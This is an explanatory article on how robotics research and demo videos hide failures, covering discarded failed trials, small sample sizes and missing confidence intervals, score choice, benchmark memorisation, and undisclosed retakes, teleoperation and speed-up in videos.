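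Quality checks can remove failures along with unusable recordings. Inspectors for *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), a dataset of demonstrations, looked for twelve kinds of defect, including frozen cameras, shaking arms, bins that the robot knocked out of place, and operators who stopped recording before the arm was back in its resting position. Gao and colleagues recommend removing corrupted recordings, such as those with sensor faults or wrong timestamps, before anyone labels the outcomes. The lab can then keep the trials in which the equipment worked and the robot failed. For the original *RoboMIND* (2024), inspectors filtered out failed demonstrations, but the team then sorted and documented them and released about 5,000, including one in which the gripper opens unexpectedly and drops a carrot.

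### Why newer methods keep them

Failures become useful once a training method uses the outcome of each attempt. A program that predicts whether a grasp will work needs examples of failed grasps, and a reward model, which scores a robot's progress, needs examples of attempts that go wrong.

Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, tested whether failed demonstrations also help a policy that learns by imitation. They collected 50 successful and 50 failed demonstrations of a simulated arm lifting a cube. They trained each version of the policy with five seeds and ran 100 trials per seed.

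| Training data | Standard method | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successes | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| 50 successes and 50 failures | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| 50 successes and the 10 failures most like them | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| 50 successes and the 10 failures least like them | 70.4% | 71.8% |

Adding all the failures to the standard method's training data made almost no difference. The new method attaches a small set of learned numbers to each demonstration and trains the policy to attend to different things in successes and failures. When the robot runs, it uses the numbers from the successful demonstration whose starting image is most similar to its own. The new method raised the success rate by nearly seven points, but about half of that gain appeared without any failures in the training data. Near misses seemed to help most, perhaps because they show the small differences that decide whether a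 grasp works. The results varied by several points between random seeds and all came from one simulated task, so they only suggest which kinds of failure help most.

Some labs now produce failures on purpose. *WorldLine* (2026) describes a program that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after a given movement. A program trained only on successes might learn that every grasp works, so the researchers also recorded missed grasps, slips and collisions.

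Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025; not the Ye who wrote the survey), in *RoboFAC*, built a dataset of 9,440 failures to train a model that explains what went wrong and suggests a correction. Of these, 8,960 are simulated. To make them, the researchers wrote a program that performed each task correctly, then replaced part of it with code that made an error at a chosen step, such as skipping the step, picking the wrong object or closing the gripper too little. Each video comes with a description of the error and the step where it happened. The other 480 come from a real, teleoperated arm. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) classes these as planned failures, in which a person made the mistake deliberately.

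Planned failures have reliable labels because somebody chose the error in advance, but they may not resemble unplanned ones. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that ordinary failures are often harder to notice, like a peg that stops just short of entering its hole. A model can also learn to recognise traces of how researchers made the failures instead of the failures themselves.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, avoided this problem by running six models on simulated tasks and saving the failures. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so the researchers could put a new policy into the middle of an old failure and see whether it recovered, which is very hard to do with a real table. They built 2,178 such scenarios. On one set of tasks, a model called GR00T N1.5 succeeded 92% of the time from the normal starting positions but only 5.7% of the time after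 a failure. Further training that included recordings of people recovering from failures raised this to 11.6%. Some of the drop is unsurprising, since a model had already failed in each of these situations. Still, the 92% success rate does not show how poorly the policy recovers from failures. The collection leaves out any failure that the robot could not have recovered from.

### Do saved failures reach readers?

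Failures saved for training don't necessarily show how often a robot fails. In *RoboFAC*, 88% of the recordings are failures, but only because the researchers wanted a lot of them. *WorldLine*'s training data have no outcome labels, because they are used only to teach the program what happens after each movement. Robin Lab, at the University of Texas at Austin, announced that Oopsie Data, a crowdsourced collection of robot manipulation failures, is open for submissions. If contributors send only their failures, the collection will show many ways a robot can fail but not how common each one is.

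Calculating a failure rate requires a record of every trial, including the successes. *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) comes close to providing one. It includes the scored trials from ArmnetBench, in which seven policies attempted 12 tabletop tasks on low-cost arms. Of the 3,118 trials, 2,288 (73%) were failures, 724 were successes and 106 reached the goal with a poor finish. All 270 attempts to push a cable into its holder failed. Each recording includes three camera views, the arm's movements, the name of the policy and the operator's verdict.

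The team didn't record the objects' starting positions, although a reader could estimate them from the first frame of the video. One operator supervised three robot stations at once, and nobody scored the trials a second time. There was no fixed time limit, so some failures may only mark the point when the operator lost patience. The researchers cut the successful recordings at the moment of success but let the failures run on, so a program could learn to spot failures from the length of the video. They excluded two trials in which the scene was set up incorrectly, and any corrupted or unlabelled recordings.

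Even so, the release lets readers check the results of trials left out of the published ranking, which is impossible with most robot papers. The ranking uses 2,518 of the trials, of which 27% were successes. The other 600 came from additional sessions that did not count towards it. Subtracting the ranking's totals from those of the full release shows that only 34 of these 600 trials, or 6%, were successes. The low rate has an innocent explanation, since the additional sessions involved the three lowest-ranked policies, one of them in an earlier version. But the ranking alone doesn't show how those sessions went. Even with the full release, readers can't reproduce the ranking exactly, because the files don't show which trials counted for two of the three policies.

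## How much do robotics papers leave out about failed trials?

Most robotics papers don't come with records of every trial, so readers can judge how often the robot failed only from the published success rate. A rate of 80% could mean 4 successes in 5 trials or 400 in 500, and some papers don't give the number of trials.

Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on robots that learn to handle objects with multi-fingered hands. Of these, 89 included tests on a real robot, and 19 of those (21%) did not report the number of trials. Thirty-nine gave the number for each task or condition (most often 10, with a median of 15), and 24 gave only a total for the whole experiment (between 12 and 750). Abuelsamen could not tell what the numbers in the other seven referred to.

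The first tally listed 34 papers as giving no trial count, but 15 of them did give counts, broken down by task, which leaves 19. The tally missed those counts because Abuelsamen used a language model to help read the papers and stored only one number for each. Other counts may still be missing, so 21% is best read as an upper limit for this sample. The sample is also one researcher's collection, mostly recent preprints in English. About two thirds of its papers from 2025 onwards state a trial count, compared with three fifths of the earlier ones, but the number of trials they report has not grown.

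In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) reviewed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The papers typically reported 10 to 20 trials per condition, and Arkhangelskiy found that none gave confidence intervals, the ranges of true success rates that fit the observed results.

Arkhangelskiy works for Positronic Robotics, which runs a robot leaderboard and promotes its own scoring method, so the company has a reason to find fault with the usual method. The 13 papers are prominent ones, not a random sample. Both reviews include the papers on the models π0 and OpenVLA, so their agreement on trial counts is weaker evidence than it looks. But readers can easily check whether a paper reports an interval, and neither review relies on guesses about what a lab did in private.

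### What can 20 trials show?

Suppose a robot puts the cup on the shelf in all 20 of its trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
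|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could still drop about one cup in seven. That upper bound on its failure rate also assumes that future trials will resemble the tested ones, which is a strong assumption when the robot was tested on only one table.

Most robots fail sometimes, and with so few trials their true success rate could be well above or below the measured one. Arkhangelskiy calculates that 7 successes in 10 trials give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 89%, and 14 in 20 give 48% to 86%.

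Comparing two policies takes many more trials, because chance affects both scores. A standard formula for the number of trials per policy is

n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and *m* is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For success rates of 60% and 70%:

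n = [1.96 × 0.6745 + 0.84 × 0.6708]² / 0.01 ≈ 356

That is 712 trials in total. With only 20 trials per policy, the lab would detect the difference about one time in ten, and the worse policy would score higher about one time in five. The two shirt-folding policies described earlier had success rates of 72% and 80% over 25 trials each. If those were their true rates, by the same formula, detecting the difference would take about 450 trials of each policy.

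Larger differences take fewer trials to detect. To distinguish 50% from 70%, the formula gives 93 trials per policy. Testing both policies from the same starting positions can reduce this number, because some of the luck cancels out. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs would be enough if the two policies had different outcomes from 30% of the starting positions, but nobody has published how often their outcomes actually differ.

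### The Toyota study

Arkhangelskiy names one exception to the usual practice, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The TRI LBM Team tested whether a policy trained on about 1,700 hours of varied recordings, and then trained further on one task, beats one trained only on that task. Besides running the 50 blind trials per condition described earlier, the team plotted the range of success rates compatible with each result.

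Across all tasks together, it does, but the results for individual tasks were less clear. On five long tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple, the success rates differed significantly in only two, even with fifty trials per condition, which is several times the usual number. When the team compared how many steps of each task the robots completed, the difference was significant in four.

The plotted ranges cover only the policies the team trained, so they don't show how much results vary with the choice of seed.

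The researchers disclosed in the paper that, after the tests, they found a coding error that had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Because of the cost, they did not repeat the real trials, but they trained a corrected model and tested it in simulation. It performed about as well as the original in normal conditions and better in changed ones. This suggests that the error did not inflate the main result, though the check covers only simulated tasks.

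### Stopping early

A lab that chooses 50 trials in advance may waste most of them if one policy is obviously better. Checking the results as they come in and stopping once the difference looks significant can save trials, but every check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Adding trials after an inconclusive result causes the same problem. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, 2025) simulated a lab that applied an ordinary test repeatedly in this way, and the lab's rate of false findings rose above the intended 5%.

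Their alternative, STEP, is a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks from the start. A lab first chooses a maximum number of trials, say 50 per policy, and an acceptable risk of a false finding, say 5%. STEP spreads the risk evenly over the trials, so each one adds 0.1 percentage points. After ten trials of each policy, the total risk of having stopped on a false finding can be at most 1%. Before the experiment, a program works out which pairs of scores at each point are lopsided enough to justify stopping while keeping the risk within that limit. The lab then runs both policies side by side and looks up their scores in the program's results as it goes.

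Snyder and colleagues tried this on results from real robots:

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more and less frequent clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
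| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different models | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

The ranges come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 trials. A higher maximum made the test slightly slower to decide, but it would have let the researchers continue if the result had been close. For the carrot comparisons, they estimate a lab would need to allow about 500 trials per policy, if the observed rates were the true ones.

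A paper that reported "similar performance" after ten trials of each policy would be wrongly treating "no decision" as evidence that the policies are equally good. The TRI LBM Team also used a sequential test for its success rates, with a stricter threshold when it compared more than two policies at once.

### When the score decides the winner

When trials have a time limit, a robot that finishes a second late fails, just like one that throws the cup. PhAIL, the benchmark run by Arkhangelskiy's company, distinguishes these outcomes by measuring how long each success takes.

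In its tests, a robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another. The curve F(t) gives the share of items it places within *t* seconds. If an item ends up somewhere the robot can't recover it, or the robot triggers a safety stop, the attempt gets an infinite time, so the curve never reaches 100%. An attempt still under way when the session ends counts as unfinished, because it would have taken longer, but no one knows how much longer.

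Here is a small example. A robot makes ten attempts. Four succeed after 10 seconds, the operator stops two at 20 seconds, three succeed after 30 seconds, and one ends with the item on the floor. The ordinary success rate is 70%. PhAIL uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for unfinished observations, which assumes that the two interrupted attempts would have gone like the others that were still open at 20 seconds. There were four of those, including the item on the floor, and three succeeded by 30 seconds. The method therefore credits the interrupted attempts with 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 successes:

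F(30) = (4 + 3 + 1.5) / 10 = 85%

If the item on the floor also counted as unfinished from the moment it fell, instead of being given an infinite time, the estimate would be 100%.

The assumption about interrupted attempts favors a robot that was repeating a grasp that had no chance of working when time ran out. This could matter a lot in PhAIL, where 64% to 89% of sessions ended in a timeout, depending on the model.

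Even with the whole curve, someone has to choose a score for the ranking. Arkhangelskiy calculated four scores from the same trials. The three best models did as follows:

| Score | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items placed within 30 seconds | 47% | **51%** | 44% |
| Average time per item, counting at most 240 seconds | 77.7 s | **77.2 s** | 100.9 s |
| Speed relative to a person, averaged over the four objects | **13.8%** | 13.3% | 10.5% |
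| Chance of placing an item faster than a person | 10.0% | 9.5% | **13.4%** |

Each model comes first at least once. The switches between π0.5 and GR00T mean little, since the differences are tiny and none of the tests could separate the two. ACT, however, moves from last to first because it placed more items very quickly but fell behind over longer times, so its curve crosses the other two. The person was about seven times faster than any of the models, so only a model's quickest placements could beat the human time. A factory manager would probably care more about the average time.

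All four scores are reasonable, but a researcher who saw this table first could choose the score that makes their preferred model win. This would be outcome reporting bias even if the paper reported every trial.

Arkhangelskiy recommends testing whether the whole curves differ before deciding which model is better. With 25 to 30 sessions per model and object, such a test could usually distinguish ACT from each of the other two models, while comparing success rates at fixed times could not. Arkhangelskiy estimates that a success-or-failure test would need about thirty times as many trials to detect a five-point difference in success rates, but this figure depends heavily on the test and the difference chosen. A test on the curves can also show that two models differ without showing which is better.

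A model's completion rate can change with the setup, and a confidence interval does not account for this. In PhAIL, GR00T completed 57.8% of its items and π0.5 completed 51.1% when the camera and the destination bin were on the same side of the table. With the camera on the opposite side, the rates were 35.6% and 45.0%. PhAIL gave each model a similar mix of the two arrangements.

### Benchmarks that hide failures

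A paper can also count every trial correctly and still reveal little about failure if the robot never faces the conditions in which it would fail. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, has this problem. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks except for tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions.

The researchers made larger changes by moving the objects, changing their appearance, rewording the instructions, altering the background or setting a slightly different task. They ran 50 trials per task. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 had all scored above 90% on the original tasks, but their success rates fell to 0% under some of the changed conditions. In one set of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time while the other two never did, a difference that was not visible in the original scores.

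The way the models failed suggests they had memorised movements. One instruction told the robot to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it reached for the empty spot. It also carried out nearly the same movement when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd".

Success rates did not always drop to 0%. They fell most when objects were moved or the task was changed, and often much less with new colours or reworded instructions. Zhou and colleagues attribute even this apparent robustness to memorisation, since rewording instructions has no effect on a model that ignores them. That is plausible, but success rates alone are not enough to prove it. The study also covers only three models, all from 2025 or earlier.

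In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) made the same complaint about LIBERO and tried another solution. They built 120 new simulated tasks and tested models trained only on recordings of real robots, so the models could not have memorised the simulated scenes. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of trials. This result is not directly comparable with its LIBERO score because the tasks and training differ.

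RoboLab also logs mistakes within successful trials. In one, the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake before completing the task.

### Are more trials too expensive?

Real trials take more resources than simulated ones. Gao and colleagues write that a real attempt uses up time, equipment and energy, and often requires a person to supervise and reset the scene. A failed attempt can also break something. Yang and colleagues call real-world testing prohibitively expensive.

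For a small university lab, the time required is a strong objection to running 356 trials per policy. Comparing two policies on one task would take 712 trials, or about 12 hours at a minute each, not counting repairs. Abuelsamen proposes a fuller protocol that would need 942 trials to compare two policies on three tasks, or about 16 hours on the same assumption. Nobody has run this protocol yet, and a task like slicing an apple would take much longer than a minute.

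Large labs do run thousands of trials. In Arkhangelskiy's table, Google's RT-1 and RT-2 papers have about 3,000 and 6,000 trials in total, but RT-2 has only around 10 to 15 per task. Spreading the trials out makes sense for measuring how a policy does across many tasks, since the overall average can be quite precise, but it gives weak support for claims about any single task.

Labs can reduce the number of trials they need or the work of running them. A sequential test saves the most trials when the difference between policies is large. Abuelsamen cites another paper by Snyder and others in which scoring partial progress established a difference in 18 trials, whereas scoring only success or failure would have taken 80. An automated system called AutoEval, also cited by Abuelsamen, ran about 850 trials in 24 hours with three human interventions, but it used a simple gripper, and more delicate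 hands would probably need more repairs. Simulation is a riskier substitute for real trials. On one task, AutoEval's developers saw the same policy succeed in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones.

Even when cost limits a lab to a few trials, its paper should report how many it ran and a confidence interval. A lab that runs ten trials can report "7 of 10" and an interval of 40% to 89%. DeXtreme, a system for turning a cube in a robot hand, reported a confidence interval from ten trials.

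### Trials that nobody counted

The audits show that some papers omit denominators and that many prominent ones omit intervals. A missing denominator may be due to carelessness, so the audits don't establish whether labs quietly discard failed trials. To find that out, someone would have to compare a lab's own log with its paper, which neither Abuelsamen nor Arkhangelskiy did.

A little evidence comes from labs that disclosed what they left out. The TRI LBM Team ran nearly 2,700 real trials and reported results from 1,800. The team noted in a footnote that some of the trials came from earlier iterations of the work. ArmnetBench likewise left 600 of its trials out of its ranking but released them. The reason seems legitimate in both cases, and it is normal to test early versions of a policy before the final comparison. A lab can therefore run far more trials than its main results contain,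 but we can't tell from these examples how often the missing trials would have changed a conclusion. Labs that disclose their omissions may also be more careful than the rest.

At the usual sample sizes, discarding even one failed trial could mislead a reader. One failure in 20 trials gives a 95% upper bound of 21.6% on the failure rate. If the student reruns the failed trial, as she did with trial 17, and it succeeds, the paper will report 20 successes in 20 trials, and a reader will calculate an upper bound of 13.9%.

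## What do robot demonstration videos leave out?

A demonstration video usually shows one successful attempt and gives no success rate, whereas a robotics paper normally reports a rate, even if it omits the number of trials. Rerunning failed attempts can therefore distort a video much more than a paper. A lab can fail nineteen times and publish a video of the twentieth attempt, while rerunning trial 17 hid only one failure.

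### Retakes

Suppose a robot succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one good take in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a robot that succeeds one time in ten, twenty attempts give 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

| True success rate | Chance of a good take in 20 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 5 |
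| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

A lab could film 29 attempts by a robot that fails nine times out of ten and have a video of a successful attempt in about two and a half hours, at five minutes per attempt.

A video of a robot succeeding on its first attempt is weak evidence of reliability, even if the video is honest. With one success in one attempt, the 95% lower confidence bound on the robot's success rate is 5%. If the viewer knows only that the robot succeeded at least once in twenty attempts, the bound drops to 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.3%.

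*Leaps, Bounds, and Backflips* is Boston Dynamics' account of filming a 2021 video in which two Atlas humanoid robots run an obstacle course. During filming, Atlas vaulted over a balance beam successfully about half of the time. On the other runs, it cleared the beam but fell backwards. Ben Stephens, who led the work on the robot's controls, said that every move had a small chance of failure and that these chances add up over almost 90 seconds.

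If the routine contained one move that worked half the time and twenty others that each worked 98% of the time, the whole routine would succeed in about 33% of takes (0.5 × 0.98²⁰). Five takes would give the company an 87% chance of at least one clean run.

Boston Dynamics also prepared to reshoot a nearly perfect take because one robot stumbled slightly while pumping its arm after a backflip. Retakes like this remove small faults that might have shown viewers that the robots can fail.

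The company has disclosed more than many others. It released the 2021 video with almost six minutes of behind-the-scenes footage, including stumbles, according to Hackaday's *Boston Dynamics Atlas Dynamic Duo Tackles Obstacle Course* (2021). It also gave a success rate of about 80% alongside a 2019 Atlas gymnastics video, according to Digital Trends' *Boston Dynamics shows off Atlas robot doing parkour in new video*.

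### Cooking ramen

*Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy* (Xu and Hauser, 2024) describes how a university lab of about 25 engineers, mostly graduate students, made a video of this kind. (This is not the Xu who worked on FAIL-Detect.) Over a year, the researchers visited the lab 45 times, for two to five hours each time, and interviewed seven key members of two projects. One project was to build a chair-shaped robot to move hospital patients. The other was to get a humanoid robot, which the study calls Dra, to walk and do simple tasks such as opening a door.

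Dra needed a lot of help. It wore a harness tethered to the ceiling. When the team tested new code for putting a hammer-like object in a box, one engineer held the robot while another braced its heels with his feet. Dra couldn't reach far, so the team marked places for the robot, the table and the hammer with bright tape. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend similar marks to make trials comparable, but this team chose the positions because the robot could succeed there.

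The robots broke down often, and the engineers spent much of their time repairing them. One engineer remembered spending about two hours on a stripped screw without fixing it. Late one night, after many failures, Dra jerkily opened a bottle. Someone shouted "This is the future!", everyone cheered, and the moment became a scene in a demo video.

*Behind the Curtain*, a 2026 Just Tech essay by the study's first author, describes this scene again. The robot had failed with the bottle for months, and the success filled about one second of video. Early in the fieldwork, a senior roboticist said that the humanoid was broken and would take at least ten hours to repair. He knew because the team had done it many times. Other repairs took from several days to two weeks. When a four-legged robot stopped working and Xu asked what had gone wrong, two engineers laughed and said there were thirty possibilities.

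According to the essay, the team saw constant failure as "ordinary and not worth mentioning to outsiders". A video can therefore leave out failures even when nobody means to hide them.

Other omissions in the lab's videos were deliberate. In one video, Dra cooks ramen in a series of numbered steps. It appears alone as it puts a pot on a burner, adds noodles and seasoning, replaces the lid and stirs, then hands the pot to a member of the team. The engineers had opened the noodle packet beforehand and put the seasoning in a plastic bottle, because Dra's grippers struggled with the small foil sachet. They poured the water themselves off camera, since a spill could damage the robot, and cut that step from Dra's routine. They framed the shots to leave out the tether, the cables and the person who was controlling Dra through a virtual reality headset.

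The lab did disclose that a person was controlling Dra, by calling the video a "VR teleoperation demo" in its title. Text in the corner showed that the footage was sped up by 2 to 4 times. Neither label covers the opened packet, the water or the failed attempts.

Xu and Hauser interpret the hidden help as care for the robot, like a nurse grooming a patient before the family visits. The later essay is harsher and calls machine autonomy a performance. Both works draw on one academic lab, where Xu deliberately approached the engineers as a friend. That probably gave her better access, but it may also have made the study more sympathetic. Both show how a lab leaves failures out, but neither reports how many takes or failures there were.

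Demonstrations can hide the people controlling a robot even from a live audience. The essay describes a speaker who asked a humanoid for a hug on stage while an operator, out of the audience's sight, controlled its every movement. At a robot race, two engineers steered a humanoid and two more supported the frame that would catch it if it fell. The person filming kept all four out of the picture.

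### Real footage, wrong impression

None of these omissions requires fake footage. The main ones are:

| What the video leaves out | What a viewer may wrongly conclude | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed takes | The robot usually succeeds | The number of attempts |
| Preparation of the scene | The robot could do this in any kitchen | A list of what people arranged or did themselves |
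| Speed-up | The robot is about as fast as a person | The playback speed |
| A human operator | The robot decides what to do | A "teleoperated" label |
| External cameras and computers | The robot finds its own way | A note on where the sensing and computing happen |

The roboticist Travis Deyle complained about several omissions in robot demonstration videos in July 2012 on his blog, Hizook. One of his examples was a group of small quadcopters at the University of Pennsylvania that flew in formation. They relied on a 20-camera motion capture system, which tracked each one to the millimetre up to a thousand times a second and cost between $20,000 and $50,000. The narration of one video mentioned the cameras, but the video of the formation flying did not.

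Deyle's example of speed-up was a video, played at 50 times real speed, of a PR2 robot folding towels. The robot needed 20 to 25 minutes per towel. The technology site CNET wrote that it could fold up to 25 towels per minute, which is at least 500 times the real rate. The speed-up explains only part of this error, because even the accelerated video would show two or three towels a minute. Perhaps the reporter turned 25 minutes per towel into 25 towels per minute. An on-screen speed label would have made the mistake easier to catch.

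Deyle wanted these facts shown as a watermark in the picture. He argued that the narration is a bad place for them because some people mute the sound, the paper because few people outside academia read papers, and the video's title because viewers easily miss it when another site embeds the video. The ramen video's speed label meets this standard, but its teleoperation label does not.

A reader who had worked at Willow Garage, the company that made the PR2, replied that the company's rules already required labels for speed-up and teleoperation in every frame. Other readers objected that a phrase like "External Camera Localization" would mean nothing to the people who needed it, and one suggested linking to a page in plain English. The objection is fair for that wording, but viewers can understand "50 times real speed" without an explanation.

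### How labels spread

In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a hand that kept slipping into the frame, which belonged to a person controlling the robot from just off screen. Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They're Legit* describes what other companies did over the next few months. Astribot put the words "no teleoperation" in the corner of a video. A co-founder of Figure wrote that its video showed no teleoperation, ran at normal speed and was one continuous shot. Sanctuary AI described its robot as autonomous.

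These companies all had something flattering to disclose, and a company whose robot needs an operator has less reason to add a label. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous, and one was partly labelled. Five came with no statement either way, and the site could not check the last one. Ten videos from a handful of companies are too few for a reliable rate, and a missing label doesn't mean that a person was controlling the robot.

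A video that doesn't make clear whether a person is controlling the robot can anger customers as well as mislead them. Paxton writes in *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* that when 1X launched NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, many people felt betrayed because the robot was teleoperated in large parts of the launch videos.

In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, from June 2026, Dipam Patel of Purdue University recommends doubting that a robot is autonomous unless the company or paper explicitly says so. He also suggests checking the playback speed and asking whether the robot has practised in the same setting. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, warns that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do everything a human dancer can. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says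 that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass, anywhere, is much harder than doing a backflip in one staged demo. He wants large-scale, quantitative tests in real environments.

*Making Robot Videos* (Kemp, 2023), a set of slides for a university class, lists questions for students to ask, starting with how many times the robot failed while the video was being made. Kemp is also an executive at the robot company Hello Robot. For a product launch, he labelled the videos from the start, posted the code that controlled the robot, and released uncut recordings of the significant tasks.

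Viewers can't answer Kemp's first question from any of the labels that companies added in 2024. A continuous shot has no cuts, but the company could have filmed thirty takes before it.

### Do viewers notice the labels?

*Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026) tested labels on 9,341 people in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Each person watched 12 of 20 videos. Some of the videos were computer-generated, and some of the real ones showed teleoperated robots. A randomly chosen group saw labels that disclosed any computer-generated images or teleoperation and pointed out visual clues, while the others saw the videos without labels.

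When videos had no labels, people correctly judged whether they contained teleoperation 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. They recognised 64.7% of the teleoperated videos but also wrongly suspected an operator in 55.4% of the others.

The labels raised overall accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, a surprisingly small gain given that the text told people when a robot was teleoperated. Many people may not have read the text or believed it. Only 27.9% of answers correctly identified the range of tasks a robot could perform, and labels added only 1.2 points. When people later watched videos without labels, this improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

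All the real footage came from the Robotics & AI Institute, where Nakajima worked, because that was the only place where the answers could be checked against the facts. Other companies' videos might be easier or harder to judge. Survey participants may also pay more attention than they would on social media, or less if they are only clicking through to finish.

Nakajima argues that labels are still worthwhile because they take almost no effort to add, and that people need to see them repeatedly. The proposed minimum is to disclose computer-generated images and teleoperation, either in a corner of the picture or in the first line of the description. Deyle would presumably accept only a label in the picture. The minimum doesn't include the number of takes, although Nakajima mentions cherry-picked successes as one of the ways well-meaning researchers mislead people.

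### The 2015 DARPA finals

When a robot performs in public, its makers can't choose which take people see. In October 2026, the Chinese company Unitree released a video of its new H2-X humanoid kicking in a car door and doing a flip off a platform about four metres high. The next day, the robot failed a side flip at a live event in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Unitree had not commented three days later. One fall, like one good take, is little evidence of how often the robot fails, and the cause is hard to determine without an explanation from the company.

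The 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, produced many more public failures and much better explanations. Robots had to do tasks that might come up after a disaster, such as driving a vehicle, getting out of it, going through a door, using a drill and climbing stairs. Teams made runs of up to an hour on two days, and operators controlled parts of the work remotely. Many robots fell. IEEE Spectrum magazine's video of the falls got 1.4 million views in a month, and DARPA's own compilation got 140,000.

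Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, asked the teams to report what had caused these events and compared the answers with the videos. The causes included:

- Operator errors. Each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.
- Software bugs. Three teams had bugs that they had missed despite extensive tests in simulation and on copies of the course. One bug helped cause a fall on the stairs.
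- Small differences from practice. KAIST, the winning team, had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell.
- Broken hardware. The Atlas robot that Atkeson's team used ran for hours, or at most days, between failures. Its two forearms rarely worked at the same time, which ruined a plan to use the drill with both hands.
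- Heat. Motors in the Atlas forearms overheated and shut down automatically.

Atkeson's team had a friendly dispute with another Carnegie Mellon University team, whose robot CHIMP was supposed to be stable but fell anyway. Some people claimed that CHIMP would have stayed up if it had moved as slowly as the Atkeson team's robot. The reports helped test this claim, and Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that moving fast made any robot fall. Hurrying did cause trouble by leading operators into mistakes, which a viewer could not have learned from a video of the falls.

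The reports were voluntary, and the people who compiled them had competed and had a stake in the dispute. They don't say what share of the failures each cause accounts for. Operator errors may be overrepresented, since operators often know at once that they pressed the wrong button, while a bug can go unnoticed. Still, few labs have published this much about why their robots failed.

Atkeson and colleagues conclude that "there is something wrong with robotics." The field had produced many convincing videos, but most robots did badly when researchers no longer controlled the test. Retakes can explain only part of the difference, because the finals added time pressure, unreliable communications and an unfamiliar site. But a robot would face all of these problems in a real disaster. At the rehearsal, where safety ropes were not allowed, Atkeson's team skipped most of the tasks because it thought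 a fall would wreck the robot.

Atkeson and colleagues also disliked the videos of falls, which were selected footage too and left the public with the message that robots are slow and fall down. They ask for videos that mix bloopers with successes and explain why the failures happened. In a later version of the paper, they urge academic roboticists to value consistent results in the real world over "videos of the rare successes".

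### What a demo can prove

If people doubt that a robot can do something at all, one successful take settles the question, however many attempts came before it. Atlas has no spine or shoulder blades, and its arms are weak for its heavy torso, so it was not obvious that it could vault over a beam. Scott Kuindersma, who led the Atlas team, described such demonstrations as "a small glimpse of what's possible". The failed takes were also useful, because the engineers searched the logs for adjustments to try.

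What a video proves depends on the help the robot received. Deyle accepts that a teleoperated video of PR1, an older Stanford robot, demonstrated what its hardware could do. The ramen video shows that Dra's arms and grippers are good enough to cook noodles from an open packet if a person makes the decisions. It is no evidence that a learned policy for the task exists, but if one later fails at the same steps, the team has some reason to check the policy before rebuilding the grippers.

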